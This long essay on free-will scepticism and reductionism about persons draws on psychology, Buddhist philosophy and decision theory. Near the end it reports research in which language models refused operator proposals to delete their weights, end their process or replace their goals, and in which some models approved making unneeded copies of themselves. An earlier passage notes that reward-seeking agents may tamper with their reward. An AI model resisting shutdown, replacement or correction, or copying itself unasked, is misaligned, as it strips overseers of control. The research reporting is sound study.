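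The initial estimate of the effect on antisocial behaviour, which includes cheating, prejudice and refusing to help, was even larger, but it came mostly from small experiments. Some small experiments find large effects by chance, and if journals prefer these to experiments that find nothing, the published average will be too high. To correct for this, the researchers worked out how the effects shrank as the experiments became more precise, and estimated that a perfectly precise experiment would find an effect of zero on antisocial behaviour. The effect was also no larger in the experiments where the reading had clearly changed people's beliefs (0.30) than in the rest (0.37), which would be surprising if the change in belief were causing the behaviour.

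The zeros for cheating, conformity and punishment are less certain. Each is based on fewer than ten experiments, too few for the correction to work reliably, and the researchers entered a zero whenever the correction would have reversed an effect's direction. Before correction, the results for punishment were compatible with anything from a fall of 0.36 to a slight rise. The meta-analysis therefore isn't good evidence that sceptics' arguments make people less punitive, but it doesn't rule this out.

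Small effects would be very hard to find by this method. If a change in belief carries over into conduct at a third of its size, a text that shifts belief by 0.29 would shift conduct by about 0.1, and researchers would need more than 3,000 participants for a good chance of detecting it. The experiment with 982 people could easily have missed an effect this small. The larger studies do rule out, at least for cheating, an effect as large as the one reported in 2008, when reading a few pages of Crick seemed to add more than four dishonest answers out of twenty.

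### What a short text changes

Even the shift in belief may be partly an illusion, because people who answer a questionnaire about free will just after reading that it doesn't exist can guess what the researchers expect. In *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (Genschow, Protzko and Braem, 2026), one text at first seemed to lower belief for a week. This lasting effect disappeared in a further experiment, which made sure that participants did not connect the later questionnaire with the earlier reading. Some people in the earlier experiments may have remembered what they were supposed to say.

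Participants whose belief in free will weakened were still far from scepticism. In the fourth study by Nadelhoffer and colleagues, 804 people rated the statement "I have free will" from 0 to 100. The average was about 73 after the determinist statements and 83 after neutral ones, whereas a free-will sceptic would presumably answer close to 0. If people who still mostly believe in free will don't cheat more, we learn little about people who have stopped believing in it.

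It is also unclear which belief the texts weaken. Those in the meta-analysis reduced belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, at least as much as belief in free will. They also made people somewhat more fatalistic. A fatalist thinks certain things will happen whatever anyone does, whereas a determinist can think they will happen because of what people do. If a student cheats because he thinks effort is pointless, fatalism may be the cause. *Implications of the TASI taxonomy for understanding inconsistent effects pertaining to free will beliefs* (2023) adds that readers may find the texts unconvincing or hard to understand. A text that makes people more fatalistic without changing their view of what people deserve would be a poor test of either Smilansky's or Pereboom's prediction.

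The questionnaires have a similar problem. Lam and Yeung, in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants and found that ordinary people mostly understand free will as the ability to choose in line with their own goals, without coercion. The evidence that they also have metaphysical requirements in mind was inconclusive. Pereboom can agree that people make uncoerced choices. He denies only that this makes them deserve blame in the basic sense. So a participant who reads that "free will is an illusion" may take it as a claim that most sceptics would reject. In the first study by Nadelhoffer and colleagues, the 79 people who read the determinist statements responded much as compatibilists would, expressing more belief in scientific determinism than the 83 who read neutral facts, but no less belief in free will.

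Researchers have tried using video games as a more vivid alternative to the texts. *Manipulating free will beliefs using online video games* (2023) describes two studies with 599 people, who played couriers collecting packages on a planet called Erta. Some could steer left or right at each fork. Others ran into invisible walls that forced them down one road, and for a third group the car followed a fixed path whatever keys they pressed. Losing control made players feel less responsible for what they did in the game. In the first study it also weakened their belief that the planet's inhabitants had free will, but in the second it didn't change their beliefs about free will in general. This is perhaps unsurprising, since losing control in a game isn't evidence about what causes human choices.

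*Priming disbelief in free will with illusionism* reports more success with techniques borrowed from stage illusionists, which moderately changed belief in free will without affecting belief in determinism or dualism. Participants remained just as inclined to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances, though one might expect disbelief in free will to weaken this habit. *The impact of free will beliefs on implicit learning* also found a change in belief, but no effect on how people learned patterns of movement without noticing them. Neither experiment measured cheating or punishment, so they don't show whether weakening belief in free will affects moral behaviour.

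The results are more encouraging for sceptics when they concern feelings about particular wrongs. Walton and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments, in which weakening belief in free will made people more forgiving of themselves and others and reduced hatred, without necessarily making them hold anyone less accountable. They also describe a study by Gill and Cerce in which people who learned about an office bully's difficult past thought he had less control over how his character formed, and became less eager for retribution. This reasoning is close to Galen Strawson's argument about responsibility for one's own character, but it applies to only one man, and people could excuse him because they thought his past was unusual while still blaming everyone else.

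### People who already doubt free will

Surveys compare people who already differ in their belief in free will, so they don't depend on changing anyone's mind. *Free will beliefs predict attitudes toward unethical behavior and criminal punishment* (Martin, Rigoni and Vohs, 2017) used answers from 65,111 people in 46 countries. People who believed more strongly in free will were more likely to say that severe punishment of criminals is essential to democracy, in both corrupt and well-governed countries. They were also slightly less tolerant of unethical acts, except in very corrupt countries.

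The survey's only two questions about free will asked whether people shape their own fate and how much freedom of choice and control they felt they had. A woman whose boss and landlord leave her few options might give a low answer to the second without having any view about determinism. Martin and colleagues say their findings "confirm causal conclusions from experimental research", but a survey taken at one time can't show what causes what. People who want to punish criminals might believe in free will because it justifies punishment. The psychologist Cory Clark has proposed something like this, although Monroe and Ysidron had trouble replicating the evidence for it.

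Walton and colleagues used a better questionnaire with 8,917 people in 44 countries. Participants read ten short accounts of minor wrongs, such as keeping too much change or denting a parked car and driving away, and rated from 1 to 7 how much the person deserved punishment. Because the question was about what people deserve, it comes closer to the philosophical dispute than most of this research. Within a country, people whose belief in free will was one standard deviation stronger gave ratings 0.11 points higher, after adjustment for age, gender, religion and politics. The link is consistent but small, and the importance of religion predicted harsher ratings more strongly, at 0.18 points. Support for the death penalty was not higher in countries with stronger belief in free will, though a comparison of so few countries could easily miss a link.

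Surveys also complicate the early claim that belief in free will makes people kinder. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals a subtle and dark side-effect of belief in free will*, reports a study in which people with stronger belief had less favourable attitudes towards gay men, although some earlier experiments had suggested that weakening the belief increases prejudice. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping* found that belief that the mind is separate from the body predicted helping better than belief in free will did. If so, early experiments that seemed to show that belief in free will matters for helping may have been picking up the effect of a different belief.

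Judges are a useful test because their opinions about punishment have real consequences. *Implications of the TASI taxonomy for understanding inconsistent effects pertaining to free will beliefs* describes an experiment in which Genschow and other researchers weakened professional judges' belief in free will, but the judges did not choose more lenient sentences. This fits Greene and Cohen's observation that the law's official rules mostly don't mention free will. A judge who applies those rules may have little room to act on a new opinion about free will, and may see no reason to. Changing the rules would require many people to change their minds for years. Greene and Cohen predicted that kind of widespread, lasting change, which a single reading can't reproduce.

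Smilansky's worry is also about the long run, because people would have to live with their excuse for some time before relying on it. Comparing convinced sceptics with believers would test this better than having people read any short text, but the two groups would differ in many other ways, as Tibetan monastics differ from lay Tibetans. A stronger test would be to follow students through a long course on free will. Months later, researchers would compare the conduct of those who became sceptics with that of classmates who didn't, in a setting the students didn't connect with the course.

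## Why accepting an argument may leave feelings unchanged

A student who became a free-will sceptic might still be furious if someone stole her bicycle. In his interview with Cogito, Parfit described two ways metaphysics could affect an attitude like hers. It might change only her belief about whether the attitude is justified, so that she thinks her fury is irrational but cannot stop feeling it. Or it might change the attitude as well. Parfit called the first possibility the more pessimistic.

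### Anger that its owner does not endorse

Suppose the student's resentment of the thief has turned into plain anger because she no longer believes that he deserves to suffer. Her pulse may still race when she passes the empty railing, but she has one less reason to ask for a harsh penalty. Parfit's interviewer suggested that someone like her might seek therapy for herself instead of punishment for the criminal. Parfit agreed, and expected that her anger would also fade sooner. He knew that his own anger at his car was irrational, which made it easier for him to think that his anger at a person was irrational too.

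The car example is weak evidence that anger at people fades quickly, because people can sneer or refuse to apologise. Much anger lasts because people keep going over what was done to them, and someone who thinks the thief deserves to suffer has a reason to keep going over the theft. If the student drops that belief, she may stop. Parfit had only his own experience to support this, and the 145 experiments on weakening belief in free will neither confirm nor refute it, because they changed belief only slightly and briefly.

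Parfit mentioned a technique from Paul Breer's book *The Spontaneous Self*. The technique is for an angry person to think "Anger has arisen here" instead of "I am angry". The person would have to do this each time they got angry, so any calming effect would come from practice as well as belief.

Parfit thought free will was an easier case than personal identity, because many people readily believe in determinism and some find it hard to believe it could be false. He felt no conflict with determinism even when making a decision. The student can therefore keep her new belief fairly easily and work on her anger, but someone who accepts reductionism about persons may keep losing the belief itself.

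### Doubts that dissolve over dinner

Hardly anyone minds if there is no answer to whether a stereo is still the same one after half its parts are replaced. Parfit (1987) found it hard to think about his own future this way. It seemed to him that he could not know everything about an operation without knowing whether he would survive it.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit wrote that Nagel had once called it psychologically impossible to believe reductionism, while the Buddha had called it very hard but possible. After reviewing his arguments, Parfit agreed with the Buddha, but only "at the reflective or intellectual level". He still had some doubts or fears, which he considered irrational.

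Hume described a more complete relapse in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). His reasoning had left him doubting almost everything, including what he was, and he imagined himself surrounded by "the deepest darkness". More reasoning did not help, but after three or four hours of dining, playing backgammon and talking with his friends, his speculations seemed "so cold, and strain'd, and ridiculous" that he had no heart to go back to them.

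Hume's doubts faded while he played backgammon with friends, though he had found no mistake in his arguments. Company and distraction explain the change much better than any new belief does. The doubts had made him miserable and he was glad to lose them, while Parfit found his conclusion consoling and had to review his arguments to recover the consolation. In both cases, the conclusion lost its emotional effect when the philosopher stopped thinking about it. Ordinary company may speed this up, because friends treat a man as the same person they dined with last week and expect him to repay money he borrowed then.

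### A belief that nobody had to learn

Buddhist philosophers have a more systematic explanation of why arguments against the self have so little effect. *Self, No-Self, and Salvation* (Eltschinger and Ratié, 2013) sets out the version held by Dharmakīrti, an Indian Buddhist who probably lived in the sixth or seventh century. He distinguished two forms of the false belief in a self. People acquire the speculative form by studying religious and philosophical treatises. Some Indian schools, for example, argued that the body must have a self controlling it, as a moving chariot must have a charioteer. A better argument can lead someone to give up a belief acquired in this way.

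The innate form of belief in a self needs no teaching. Nearly all sentient beings have it, including wild animals and birds. Only long mental cultivation can remove it, and even a buddha cannot remove it from somebody else's mind. Dharmakīrti used the distinction to answer the objection that, if belief in a self causes suffering and rebirth, people should be free as soon as they see that there is no self. He replied that this first insight leaves the innate belief in place.

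Dharmakīrti also thought that feelings such as anger depend on this belief. People become attached to whatever they regard as "I" or "mine", and hostile to whatever threatens it. On this account, the student is angry partly because she regards the bicycle as hers, and a seminar on free will doesn't change that.

Gyaltsab Je (1364–1432), a Tibetan commentator, drew a similar distinction when explaining verse 9.57 of Śāntideva's *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, which denies that a person's teeth, hair or nails are the self. He considered the objection that nobody thinks they are their teeth, only that the teeth are theirs. He answered that people innately believe in an "I" that exists in its own right. He argued that such an "I" would have to be a part of the body or mind, all the parts together, or something separate from them, and that it is none of these. Gyaltsab therefore aimed mainly to refute this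 innate belief, and saw refuting philosophers' theories as only part of the job. But someone who accepts his argument may still have the innate belief.

Parfit told the journal Cogito that most modern people reject the idea of souls, yet still think about their own identity in a way that would be justified only if they had something like a soul.

If someone accepts the argument but still fears death, a Buddhist can always say that the innate belief in a self remains. To test this explanation, we need evidence of the innate belief other than the fear it is supposed to explain.

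### Velleman's birthday cake

Locke's and Parfit's arguments have convinced the American philosopher David Velleman that he has no enduring self, but he still feels as if he had one. In *So It Goes*, Velleman (2006) tries to explain why. An enduring self, in his sense, is wholly present at every moment of its existence. A symphony doesn't endure in this sense, because an orchestra plays only part of it at any moment. Velleman thinks people are like symphonies, with different stages at different times, and that memory makes them seem to endure.

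David Velleman remembers blowing out the candles on a birthday cake in 1957, picturing the cake as a five-year-old saw it. A stranger called Jane Doe could imagine the same scene from the same position and think "I am the birthday boy". She wouldn't conclude that she had once been a boy called David, because the "I" in the imagined scene is the boy. The "I" in Velleman's memory is also the boy, but Velleman can hardly help taking it to be the man who is now remembering. Because he confuses the two, it seems to him that his whole present self was at the party. He makes the same mistake about a future self when he looks forward to something.

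In an interview with the journal Cogito, Parfit gave a similar explanation, which he took from Bernard Williams. Someone who imagines being Napoleon at Waterloo may confuse this with imagining that they themselves are Napoleon. They may then conclude that they are really something that could have been in Napoleon's body instead of their own.

Velleman argues that the illusion of an enduring self also makes time seem to pass. If my whole self exists at nine o'clock and again at ten, midnight has come closer to me. A symphony's last note is closer to midnight than its first, but each note stays where it is in time, so the symphony doesn't move toward midnight as I seem to. Someone who really lost the sense of an enduring self would therefore also stop feeling that time was passing. Velleman thinks no argument could change experience this much, so he isn't surprised that Buddhists prescribe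 arduous meditation. His evidence for the link between self and time, which he admits is slight, is that he loses track of both when a game or a book absorbs him and becomes painfully aware of both when he is bored.

Velleman therefore doubts that Parfit had much reason to feel consoled. Parfit had complained of moving faster and faster through a glass tunnel towards darkness. Velleman says that the remedy is to stop moving, and that removing the glass doesn't help. Learning that one's future is less fully one's own gives only "the cold comfort of having nothing to lose".

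If Velleman is right, the sense of an enduring self will probably survive an argument against it, just as a stick half under water still looks bent to someone who understands refraction. But the feelings that go with this sense could still change. Someone who knows the stick is straight won't try to straighten it, and Parfit could feel time passing and still be less afraid of death while he remembered the arguments. Velleman similarly thinks that much of what makes pain unbearable is panic that it will never end, and that knowing the self doesn't endure can remind him to attend to the present moment. As with Parfit's arguments, the knowledge helps only when he remembers to use it.

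### Meditation, ayahuasca and the fear of death

If Velleman and the Buddhists are right, long practice should affect feelings that argument does not change. Some evidence suggests that even short practice affects what people say about death. *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of brief mindfulness exercises. *Embracing change* (2025) cites work by Anālayo and colleagues as showing that mindfulness training reduces people's reported fear of death.

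*Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* (Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana, 2025) examined whether what people say about death differs from how their brains respond to it. The study tested 50 people who had taken ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew from the Amazon, at least eight times (58 on average). It compared them with 38 experienced meditators and 24 people from the general population, whom the same laboratory had tested earlier.

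Participants saw a word that was either about death or merely negative, while a scanner recorded their brains' magnetic activity. Below the word, their own face or a stranger's appeared several times, followed by a blend of the two. The brain normally responds to such a change within about 300 milliseconds. In the general population, the researchers detected no response when people saw their own face with a word about death, but they found one in the other three conditions. They interpret this as denial, an automatic assumption that death happens only to other people.

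The meditators' brains responded when they saw their own faces with words about death. The ayahuasca users' brains, like those of the general population, showed no detectable response. Yet when the ayahuasca users answered yes or no to 31 possible reasons for fearing death, they reported much less fear than the general population (by 1.16 standard deviations) and less than the meditators (by 0.44). The ayahuasca users seem to have changed what they thought and said about death without changing this faster brain response.

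The faster response may have little to do with fear. Among the ayahuasca users, the measure of denial had no detectable link with how afraid of death they said they were. Those with more of the supposed denial were somewhat more satisfied with their lives, but this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of correlations the researchers tested. People also chose for themselves whether to meditate or take ayahuasca. Those who already found it easier to think about death may have been more likely to keep meditating.

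Subject to those limits, repeated practice explains the meditators' results better than a single overwhelming experience does. Ayahuasca users who had felt their sense of self dissolve most completely, or who had attended the most ceremonies, were no closer to the meditators' pattern than other users. Doctrine and community do not seem to be enough either, since the Tibetan monastics in the 2018 study had both and were unusually afraid of annihilation. *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (Garfield, Nichols and colleagues, 2015) also found that growing up in a Buddhist culture often affects attitudes to the self and death, but not always in the expected direction.

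Beliefs may matter more for the fear people report. *Embracing change* found that accepting impermanence statistically helped explain the differences between ayahuasca users and non-users in how they dealt with death.

### Experiences that change beliefs

Psychedelic experiences may also change metaphysical beliefs without any argument. Timmermann and colleagues surveyed people online before and after they used a psychedelic (*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, 2021). Afterwards, people were less inclined to think that everything is physical, and more inclined towards fatalism and panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of mind. The changes lasted at least six months, except for the increase in fatalism. Data from a separate controlled trial supported the survey results.

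Other people may have influenced these changes. The changes depended partly on how impressionable someone was beforehand, and the researchers' model suggested that feeling emotionally in tune with others during the experience helped produce them. If everyone else in the room talks about a universal consciousness, a newcomer may well use the same idea to explain what she felt.

Later evidence makes lasting changes less certain. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* (2024) describes two studies by Nayak and colleagues. In the first, a single psychedelic experience increased several non-physicalist beliefs. In the more recent one, the researchers followed people over time and found little or no change.

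Even when beliefs change, they don't necessarily move towards Parfit's. A woman who has felt her self dissolve might decide that there are no souls, or that everybody shares one soul, and she might find either thought comforting. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics* (2024) connects past psychedelic use with wellbeing through idealism, roughly the view that reality is fundamentally mental. A statistical link like this can't show that the belief made anyone happier, but if the belief did, the comfort came from a theory that few reductionists accept. The experience may explain why she changes her mind, but her earlier beliefs and her companions probably have more influence on which theory she adopts.

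### Losing the feeling and keeping the belief

In depersonalisation, people feel detached from their own thoughts, emotions or bodies, as if they were watching themselves from outside. *Continuous and cumulative trauma, trauma appraisals, and depersonalisation-derealisation* (2026) notes that brief episodes are common, but for some people the state persists and becomes highly distressing. They can usually still tell what is real. Someone with depersonalisation may keep a belief about the self but lose the feeling that goes with it, which is the reverse of Velleman's experience. One statement on the standard questionnaire describes feeling detached from memories, as if one had not been involved in them. This is close to the separation between the remembering "I" and the remembered "I" that Velleman thought no argument could produce.

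Depersonalisation seldom brings the relief that Parfit described. One patient who was usually moved by music said that now "it might as well be someone mincing potatoes". It doesn't protect people from fear either. According to *Co-occurrence of dissociation and anxiety and depressive disorders in adults* (2026), about 41% of patients in a series of 204 and 43% in a series of 223 also had an anxiety disorder. In another study, 49 of 61 people with panic disorder felt during panic that they or their surroundings were unreal. People can therefore feel unreal and terrified at once, though a weaker sense of self may not be what makes them anxious, since anxiety often sets off depersonalisation.

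Some meditators nevertheless welcome similar states. *A cross-sectional survey on depersonalization/derealization and meditation-induced alterations of the self* (Pons, Galante and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people whose episodes had started through meditation with 61 whose episodes had other triggers, most often stress or anxiety. The meditation group's average depersonalisation score was 92.8 and the other group's was 108.5, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Most people in both groups scored above the clinical threshold of 70. On a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 7 (very pleasant), however, the meditation group rated their experiences 4.38 on average, compared with 3.01 for the other group.

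The meditators may have liked the state more because of what they thought it was. Someone who has read that meditation dissolves the self may take a feeling of detachment as progress, while someone who hasn't may think she is losing her mind. Pons and colleagues could not test this, because they didn't ask whether people practised within a tradition such as Buddhism. The groups also differed in mental health, with 43% of those with other triggers reporting a current mental disorder, compared with 12% of the meditators. And a state that begins in trauma is likely to be unpleasant whatever the person believes about it.

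Half of the meditators had also had episodes with other triggers. The eight who completed the survey for both kinds of episode reported fewer difficult emotions in the episodes that came from meditation. Eight is a very small number, but differences in personality can't explain the result, since the same people reported both kinds. The circumstances of an episode, perhaps including a supportive community, therefore seem to affect how distressing it is.

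Of the meditators who rated their episodes, 77% reported at least some unpleasantness. Among people above the clinical threshold, meditators did not fare significantly better than non-meditators on difficult emotions such as fear and despair. More than a third of the meditators had their first episode within 100 hours of practice, and those who had practised longer did not find the episodes more pleasant. A reductionist who meditates to feel what she already believes may therefore succeed sooner than she expects, but may find the experience unpleasant.

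## When an agent's goals refer to things its new world model lacks

A machine that chooses its actions by calculating how good each outcome would be can't do the calculation if its goal mentions something that its latest model of the world leaves out. A woman who stops believing in an inner self can go on dreading old age out of habit, but the machine has no such habit.

Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains, and its utility function scores how good each possible state is. De Blanc imagined an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not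 clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The region hasn't changed, but the agent can no longer work out which of the region's states are good.

We could prevent the crisis by never letting the agent change its ontology, but then it could never correct a mistaken picture of the world. We could also define its goal entirely by what it senses, since its inputs stay the same whatever it believes about their causes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI works this way, and always tries to maximize the numbers it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because programmers want an agent to change things in the outside world, and the reward only stands in for those changes. An agent that pursues the reward itself may tamper with whatever supplies it.

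### Four squares become five

De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal into the new ontology. The agent's utility function, U, can score only the states in the old ontology, O₀, so the agent needs a map, φ, from each state in the new ontology, O₁, to its counterpart in O₀. To score a new state, the agent applies φ and then U, written U∘φ. If a new state has no exact counterpart, φ can spread it over several old states in proportions that add up to one. Its score is then the average of their scores, weighted by those proportions.

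The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wanted it to depend on how the two models work, not on how anyone has labelled their states. Both models describe the same world, so each should be able to reproduce the other's predictions. Suppose we translate a state of the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict what happens after some action, and translate the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, which requires a second map, from O₀ to O₁. After translation, the two models should also predict the same observations. De Blanc's program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

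He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past either end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U assigns 1 to that square and 0 to the others. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc ran the program ten times from random starting points and kept the best result, which matched the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one. It matched the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. φ divided the middle square almost equally between the old second and third squares. U∘φ still assigns 1 to the right end and 0 to every other square, so the agent should walk to the right end, as most of us would expect. De Blanc allowed that someone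 might instead tell the agent to stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought, but he found this less plausible.

The goal carries over because the right end is easy to recognise in both models. The agent can see when it is there, and moving right has no effect. The squares in between all look the same to it. If its goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the new second square would score 1 and the middle square about 0.5, so standing on the middle square would count as a partial success that nobody had planned for.

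De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too long to compute for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. φ also assigns every new state to something in the old model, even if nothing there resembles it, because the proportions have to add up to one.

### Self, other people and dumb matter

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in 2012 that people can have ontological crises too. He began with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model of the world that contains coins, furniture and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function needs a list of everyday objects with shapes and colours as input, and the new model doesn't provide one.

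Human values seem to depend on similar inputs. Dai thinks the Self, Other People and Dumb Matter are basic kinds of thing in our everyday models. To be selfish, someone only has to treat whatever is marked as Self in their model differently from everything else. An AI whose model contained only particles would first need a detailed description of which particles it was. Similarly, pain belongs to a person in the everyday model, but a list of particles and their positions doesn't specify who is in pain or how much.

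According to Dai, people avoid the crisis by keeping their everyday model, along with their values, and using physics only for particular jobs. An engineer can use quantum mechanics at work without deciding which movements of particles count as her daughter's toothache. Dai thought this was rather clever, but he doubted it would still work if people could make huge numbers of copies of themselves or merge their minds.

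Dai did not count losing faith in God as a severe crisis, because the person's world model still contains Self, Other People and Dumb Matter. But a small change to a model can remove most of what somebody cares about. A monk who has arranged every day around God may lose nearly all his goals at once, while a physics student can learn that everything is made of quantum fields and still want the same things as before. Giving up libertarian free will is also a small change by Dai's measure, since people, choices and burglaries all remain, but anyone who cares a great deal about giving criminals what they deserve has lost something important.

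### Two ways for a translation to fail

Neither de Blanc nor Dai worked through the philosophers' cases of replicas, divided brains and burglars. Simplified versions of these cases show that the two changes of belief cause different problems.

A traveller is deciding whether to use Parfit's teletransporter. Her old model contains an inner self, so any journey ends in either "I survive", which she scores 1, or "I die", which she scores 0. She could instead spend several months on a perfectly safe spaceship, an option she scores 0.7. Her new model contains bodies, memories and causes, but no inner self. Landing safely in the spaceship still maps to "I survive", and being blown up on the way would still map to "I die".

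The replica on Mars is more like the middle square in the corridor. It will step out of the machine and remember her childhood whether or not it counts as her in the old model, so both old outcomes fit everything anyone on Mars will observe. If φ assigns 90% of this outcome to "I survive", the teletransporter scores 0.9 and she should use it, but if φ assigns only half, it scores 0.5 and she should take the spaceship. She could know every fact about the machine and still have no reason to choose one figure over the other. Since she has nothing left to find out, the figure is not the chance that she will survive.

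The traveller would not avoid this problem by defining her goal in terms of her own experiences. If she wants only pleasant experiences, she still has to decide whether the replica's experiences will be hers. De Blanc avoids this question by treating an agent's sensors as fixed, which settles which observations belong to it.

Division is slightly different because de Blanc requires that labels not affect φ, which rules out some answers. When surgeons put the two halves of Derek's brain into two bodies, the resulting people, Lefty and Righty, differ only in their labels, so φ can't count Lefty as Derek and Righty as somebody else. Parfit uses the same symmetry to argue that Derek cannot be just one of them. But φ could split the outcome equally between "Derek is Lefty" and "Derek is Righty". Derek survives in both, so the operation would score 1. φ could also map the whole outcome to "Derek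 is neither", which scores 0. Both maps treat the two men alike, so the requirement doesn't settle whether Derek should fear the operation.

The burglar's victim has no such trouble finding an answer. Suppose his old model divides harmful acts into those that were ultimately up to the person, like most burglaries, and those that were not, like a sleepwalker's. He counts the wrongdoer's suffering as good in the first case and bad in the second. A free-will sceptic's model contains no acts of the first kind, so φ maps every act to "not ultimately up to the person". The victim can keep his rule about when suffering is good, but no act in the new model meets its condition. U∘φ therefore has a definite value in every case and always counts the suffering as bad.

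But De Blanc's test would probably not produce this map. In the victim's old model, a burglar who acts freely makes plans, stays away if he sees a police car and may apologise when someone confronts him. A sleepwalker does none of this. Real burglars still behave like the free burglar, so a method that selects for accurate prediction would still class burglaries as free, much as a compatibilist does. The sceptic will object that this translation keeps what helped predict burglars' behaviour but drops the condition that made them seem to deserve suffering. Accurate prediction can't settle that disagreement, so the victim also needs some other way to choose among translations.

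### How people differ from de Blanc's agent

De Blanc's agent has an explicit utility function, so its goal stops working at a definite moment. The woman with the pension has never assigned scores to her possible futures. She may not notice a problem until somebody asks why she is saving, and even then she can make her next payment without an answer. She also keeps using her old model, as Hume and Parfit did whenever they stopped thinking about their arguments. An ontological crisis is therefore more likely to leave a person unable to justify what she does than unable to act.

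People also have nobody to ask what their values were for. If the corridor agent started standing in the wrong place, its programmers could remember what they had wanted and correct the map. Human concern for survival comes from evolution and upbringing, neither of which involved replicas, so we can't tell from its origins whether it should cover replicas.

Most current AI systems are unlike de Blanc's agent too. A language model gets its behaviour from training on text and examples, and no programmer writes down a score for each state of the world. De Blanc was describing an agent that someone might build. He also hoped that studying people would help with the design, because programmers who want a machine to serve human values may need to know how humans reinterpret those values when their beliefs change.

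Some theorists think the crisis comes from a mistake about what goals are. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions, even approximately. He criticises the assumption that a rational agent must score complete physical descriptions of the universe. On that assumption, someone who cares about beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks, and every advance in physics could make that function useless.

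Demski illustrates an alternative with Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, in which an agent assigns values directly to events it can think about, such as "my sister gets better". The agent doesn't have to assign a value to a whole universe, or even assume that a complete description of one exists. Tables and quarks have the same standing, since the agent infers both from experience. This resembles Johnston's claim that ordinary concern doesn't need metaphysical support.

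The framework does require that if an event can happen in several ways, its value is the average of the values of those ways, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the traveller thinks that, if she gets to Mars, there is a 60% chance she will have gone by spaceship and a 40% chance she will have used the teletransporter. If she values arriving by spaceship at 0.7 and arriving as a replica at 0.5, she must value getting to Mars at 0.62. But she could also value arriving as a replica at 0.9, provided she then valued getting to Mars at 0.78. Under this framework, she doesn't have to rewrite a utility function when she stops believing in an inner self, but she still has to decide how much she cares about the replica.

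One reviewer of Demski's essay complained more generally that the framework offers only a hint of a solution. It doesn't specify the language in which an agent describes events, or how the values of those events should change as the agent learns more. The reviewer preferred infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents that is meant to solve the problem while keeping utility functions, though it restricts what the agent can value.

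### Telling a language model what it is

Researchers can give a language model a new identity with one line of instructions, which they can't easily do with a person. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models lists of good and bad words and asked them to write the name of one of two AI systems beside each word. GPT-4o favoured neither ChatGPT nor Claude when it wasn't told which model it was. 91% of its answers favoured ChatGPT when it was told that it was ChatGPT, compared with 0.4% when it was told that it was Claude. The line "You are not ChatGPT" did not have the same effect as "You are ChatGPT", so mentioning the name was not enough.

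This shows that the preference follows the name, but a name contains little information about what a model is. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) studied personal identity more directly. They trained five open models further on 1,200 short questions and answers about what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned to identify as its weights, the numbers that a network acquires in training. Other versions learned to identify as the running process, the whole family of related models, their goal or their preferences. The answers also covered what would end each of these, but not what the model wants or ought to do.

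Hao and Ho then presented each version with proposals to end one of these things while leaving the others alone. In one, the model has a job checking records, and its operator suggests replacing its weights and deleting every copy of the old ones. The new weights would do the job equally well, and the operator lets the model decide. The table shows the average rate at which the five models rejected each proposal.

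| Proposal | Version trained to identify with what would end | The other four trained versions | Original models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all copies of the weights | 71% | 24% | 53% |
| End the running process | 62% | 7% | 29% |
| Retire the model family | 82% | 58% | 39% |
| Replace the goal | 69% | 62% | 69% |
| Replace the preferences | 91% | 67% | 97% |

In every row, the models defended a thing more often when they had learned to call it "I". The difference is large for weights and running processes, and small for goals. Hao and Ho describe their main figures as increases over the original models, but their per-model results fit a comparison with the other trained versions much better. The original models defended their goals as often as the versions trained to identify with them, and defended their preferences slightly more often. So the training mostly made models more willing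 to give up whatever they had not learned to identify with. One of the original models refused to answer most of these questions, which makes the last column less reliable.

Another proposal was to shut the model down, delete its weights and let an exact copy running elsewhere take over its work. The original models approved this in 47% of their answers. The versions trained to identify with their weights approved the exact copy in 74% of answers, but an unrelated replacement in only 18%. The versions that identified with the running process usually rejected both replacements, approving the exact copy in 11% of answers.

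Hao and Ho present this as a test of Parfit's conclusion that identity is not what matters in survival. But the answers look more like the ordinary view he was attacking. The first group, which had learned that anything with the same weights is the same individual, mostly accepted the copy. The second, which had learned that even an exact copy is someone else, mostly refused it. Parfit would say that having the copy is about as good in both cases, whatever we call it.

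The training also affected whether models approved of making an extra copy of themselves that nobody needed. In versions whose "I" could exist in several places at once, approval rose from 15% to between 42% and 53% on average. It rose in four of the five models, but in the fifth, Gemma, it fell from 69% to 12% or less.

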